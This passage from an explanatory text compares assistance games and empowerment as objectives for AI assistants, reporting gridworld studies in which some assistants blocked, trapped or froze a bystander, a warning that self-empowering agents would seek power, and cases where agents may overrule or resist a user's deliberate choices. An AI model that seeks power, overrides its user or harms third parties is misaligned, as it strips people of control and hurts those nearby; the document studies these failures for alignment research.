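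*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures the empowerment of the agents themselves. An agent's own empowerment tends to rise with its success at tasks, so it could serve as a test of ability. But it would be a poor training objective, since Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would seek power in general.

### Helping one person at another's expense

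An agent that increases its user's influence may reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this on small simulated grids that a user shared with a bystander. Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to help with the user's inferred goal. They counted the bystander as disempowered if an assistant left the bystander with less influence than one that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 layouts for each set of abilities.

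| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Neither objective included the bystander or gave any assistant a reason to harm them. Still, some assistants stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach, and others left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did not help the user.

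The objectives differed significantly only for the two most capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The empowering assistant calculated the user's influence as if the bystander moved at random, so it already allowed for those movements. If this explanation is right, the empowering assistant did better partly because of how the researchers modelled the bystander, and a different model could change the result.

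Another objective rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts, an assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's influence in 52% of these and made no significant difference in the rest. But it also reduced the user's reward. The designer therefore has to decide how much weight to give the bystander, just as the traffic-smoothing team had to balance the occupant's petrol use against everyone else's.

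*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) argues that standard empowerment ignores people's limited rationality, whether they reach their goals, and how to combine the interests of several people. It proposes an objective that addresses all three. This objective relies on a model of human behaviour, which can include what people know about the agent and expect from others. It is more realistic than standard empowerment but loses some of the simplicity that made empowerment attractive.

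### Comparing the two answers

| | Assistance games | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | The person has a stable goal that the prior includes, and the agent can interpret their actions | The agent can observe the person's actions, and more influence is good for them |
| Computing cost | Planning while unsure of the goal | Estimating the effects of many possible actions |
| A user who is wrong | The agent may overrule the user if it is confident enough | The agent doesn't judge the goal but may resist choices that reduce the user's options |

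In an assistance game, the agent needs a prior over people's goals and a model of how people pursue them, and errors in either can make it confidently unhelpful. Empowerment in its basic form needs neither, but it relies on a general assumption about what is good for people. That assumption is plausible when someone is trapped behind blocks but much less plausible when someone is trying to land.

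Both take a lot of computation to work out exactly. In an assistance game, only the person's goal is hidden, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the two-player problem to one with a single decision-maker. The reduced problem is exponentially easier than the general problem of two players with private information, but still hard. A game with 1,000 situations and 20 possible goals has 20,000 combinations to track, and no computer could list 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. AssistanceZero approximates the answer with a network. Once trained, the network worked just as well without the planning program. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a repeated version of the game, so the amount of computation depends partly on how a designer sets up the problem.

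The number of action sequences to consider when computing empowerment grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks. With Lunar Lander's six actions, there are about 60 million ten-step sequences. The faster substitutes avoid this growth, but they measure something slightly different, such as the spread of a craft's final positions or the predictability of a programmer's next words. A designer has to check that increasing the substitute also increases the person's influence.

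How an assistance-game agent and an empowering agent treat a mistaken user depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a driver starts to change lanes without having seen a lorry. The assistance-game agent would infer that the driver doesn't want to crash, and would have a reason to intervene. An empowering agent that looks a few seconds ahead would also have a reason to intervene, because a crash would leave the driver with little influence over anything.

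The two objectives differ more when the driver acts deliberately. If the driver takes a slow coastal road for the view, an assistance agent whose prior contains only fast routes may treat this as an error and correct it. An empowering agent's objective doesn't take the view into account. But if the driver turns into a dead-end street to go home, an empowering agent may resist the turn because it leaves the driver with fewer places to go next. Neither objective guarantees the deference that Tallinn and Ngo want, in which the agent doesn't act when its user has told it not to.

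Du and colleagues suggest that an agent could help with the inferred goal when it is confident and try to increase the person's influence when it isn't. In their failed trials, where a block sat on the person's true goal, moving the block would have increased the person's empowerment and let them finish, even though the agent had inferred the wrong goal.
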